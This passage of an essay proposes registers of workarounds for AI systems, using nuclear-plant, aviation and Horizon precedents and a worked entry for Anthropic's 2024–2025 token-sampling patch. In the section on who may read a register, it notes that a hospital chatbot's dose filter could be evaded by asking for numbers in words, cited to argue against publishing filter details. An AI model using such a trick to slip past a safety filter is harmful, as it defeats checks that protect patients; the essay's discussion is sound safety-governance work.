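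EPRI's answer is to combine the log with rewards for innovation and creative problem solving, as long as people take risks prudently. Airlines that audit routine flights go further and promise not to discipline anyone over what observers see. An organization with a register could make the same promise and let staff enter old measures late without explaining the delay. The register would still miss some measures, so it can't replace observation and file searches.

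### Faults that look accepted

An entry can also make a fault look as if someone has dealt with it. A new employee who sees that managers have renewed a measure six times may assume that they checked it each time. Vaughan's work on NASA bears most directly on this worry, since NASA had recorded the foam strikes. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* lists the tolerance of foam shedding among the causes of Columbia's loss.

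EPRI takes the opposite view, that regular reviews keep workarounds from becoming normal. It also mentions once-routine practices that plants no longer accept, such as holding an electrical contactor in place with a wooden broomstick to force a motor to keep running. Workers can evidently get used to a dangerous practice without a signed entry to reassure them. The worry that a register makes workarounds seem normal is still a good reason to make each renewal harder than the last, as the FAA does with repeated extensions of an airline's repair deadlines.

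### Do listed measures close faster?

There is very little evidence on whether a register speeds up repairs. EPRI's investigators asked plants about the size of their maintenance backlog, whether they measured open workarounds and how many they would tolerate, but EPRI's guideline gives no figures for any of these and doesn't report whether plants' age limits worked. Fujitsu deliberately left some entries in its Horizon log open, so listing a fault doesn't guarantee its repair. There is no comparable set of unlisted faults to show whether the listed ones would have stayed open even longer without the log.

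Even good data would be easy to misread. Suppose a plant starts ten workarounds a month. Nine last a month, until a spare part arrives, and the tenth lasts two years, until a major outage. The average workaround then lasts 3.3 months, and 90% close within a month. But at any time about 33 are open, 24 of them are the long ones, and the average open entry is almost nine months old. A supporter of registers could quote the first two figures and a critic the others, all from the same list.

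Any count of closures should separate repairs from workarounds written into the plant's permanent procedures. Otherwise a plant could empty its register without repairing anything.

A fair test would introduce a register at half of a company's sites, chosen at random. Observers would note the workarounds in use at every site, then return a year later to see which of the underlying faults the company had repaired. Observers are necessary because the sites without a register would have no list of workarounds to compare.

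### Who should be able to read it

Objections to publishing a register are often much stronger than objections to keeping one. Suppose the hospital's dose filter blocks any reply with a number followed by "mg". Anyone who read this in a public register could get around the filter by asking the chatbot to write the number in words. Similar knowledge about a filter against help with weapons could be far more dangerous.

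Companies also have legal reasons for secrecy. A dated entry is evidence that the company knew about a fault, as the Horizon log was in the subpostmasters' lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer to keep no log or to keep the entries vague. But the Horizon log was private and the claimants still obtained it, so secrecy offers limited protection. The Post Office would also have been better placed to avoid wrongly accusing subpostmasters if it had asked to read the log.

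Disclosing workarounds to a regulator rather than the public avoids most of the risk of abuse. The FDA's correction reports and the model reports under the EU's code already work this way. Both provide some outside scrutiny without a public list of filters, but only if the regulator has time to read them.

Customers sometimes need to know about such changes too. In its account of the 2025 faults, Anthropic warned that the corrected way of choosing tokens could slightly change which ones Claude considered, so in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their own settings. Users who had tuned those settings to the old behaviour had in effect made a correction of their own, which then needed revising.

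| Reader | What to share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the system | The whole entry | Managers use entries to find culprits |
| Regulator | The fault, the measure, its dates and any failures | Nobody reads the reports |
| Customers | Measures that affect their own use, and notice before removal | Details spread to people who want to get past a filter |
| Public | The limit, and in general terms what the company does about it | Abuse and lawsuits |

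### A possible register entry

An entry for an AI system could have ten fields. Most have a precedent in industry records, and those marked "proposed" don't.

| Field | What staff write in it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying condition | The fault or limit, and its cause if known | EPRI's form |
| Measure | What staff added or changed | EPRI's form |
| Kind | Patch, filter, changed procedure or human checking | Proposed; security advisories use other categories |
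| Owner | A named person who can get the fault repaired | EPRI's form, which has a discipline or sponsor |
| Start | The date when the measure first took effect, which renewals don't change | EPRI's form; UK rule on deferred aircraft defects |
| Expiry | A review date and a closing condition | Aircraft deferrals and bypass logs for the date; only partial for the condition |
| What it depends on | Model version, other measures and other people's procedures | Partial, in open problem reports for aircraft software |
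| People's workload | Minutes per shift, and number of catches per month | Proposed; EPRI has supervisors judge the burden |
| Removal test | What happened without the measure, on which cases, and when | Proposed |
| Linked incidents | Reference numbers | US device correction reports |

An example from EPRI shows why it is useful to know what a measure depends on. If one generating unit is leaking air, operators can connect it to another unit's vacuum pumps. If one of the units then trips, the other may lose its vacuum and trip as well, unless operators isolate it immediately. Similarly, a prompt patch may stop working when the model changes, even if no one has edited the patch.

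The workload field would record the minutes per shift that each workaround takes, so the aggregate review could total them. EPRI's investigators asked plants whether they ever had to call in staff on overtime to manage open workarounds, and a supervisor with these totals could anticipate that need. The entry would be zero for a patch that runs by itself and might be 90 minutes for a nurse who reads messages.

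### The entry for Anthropic's workaround

An entry for Anthropic's December 2024 workaround might have read as follows just before the company removed the workaround in late August 2025. The wording is invented, but the facts come from Anthropic's published account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Underlying condition | On Google's TPU chips, Claude sometimes drops the most probable token at temperature zero. Cause: a precision mismatch, found by 11 August |
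| Measure | Extra code in the step that chooses the next token |
| Kind | Patch |
| Owner | Not public |
| Start | December 2024 |
| Expiry | No published date. Closing condition, in effect: engineers fix the cause |
| What it depends on | The TPU version of the code and the compiler's precision setting |
| People's workload | Probably none once installed |
| Removal test | None described |
| Linked incidents | None described |

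An engineer reviewing this entry would have found little reason to keep the workaround, because the closing condition seemed to be met. The entry's list of dependencies could include only what people knew, so it would have left out the top-k compiler bug. An entry with only the fields that industry records already have would not have prevented the removal.

The removal test is the field that might have alerted the team, because an engineer can fill it in without suspecting a second fault. The team could have run the new code with and without the workaround and counted how often each version dropped the most probable token. It could also have compared the results with those from the Amazon and Nvidia chips that Claude runs on, since Anthropic holds Claude to the same standard on all hardware.

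The test could still have missed the bug. If the bug affected two of 20 possible batch sizes and the engineers tried three at random, they would have had about a 28% chance of trying an affected one.

An engineer could also have written just "passed standard evaluations" in the removal test field and taken the workaround out the same day. Anthropic ordinarily checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It later said that its evaluations hadn't captured the problems users were reporting.
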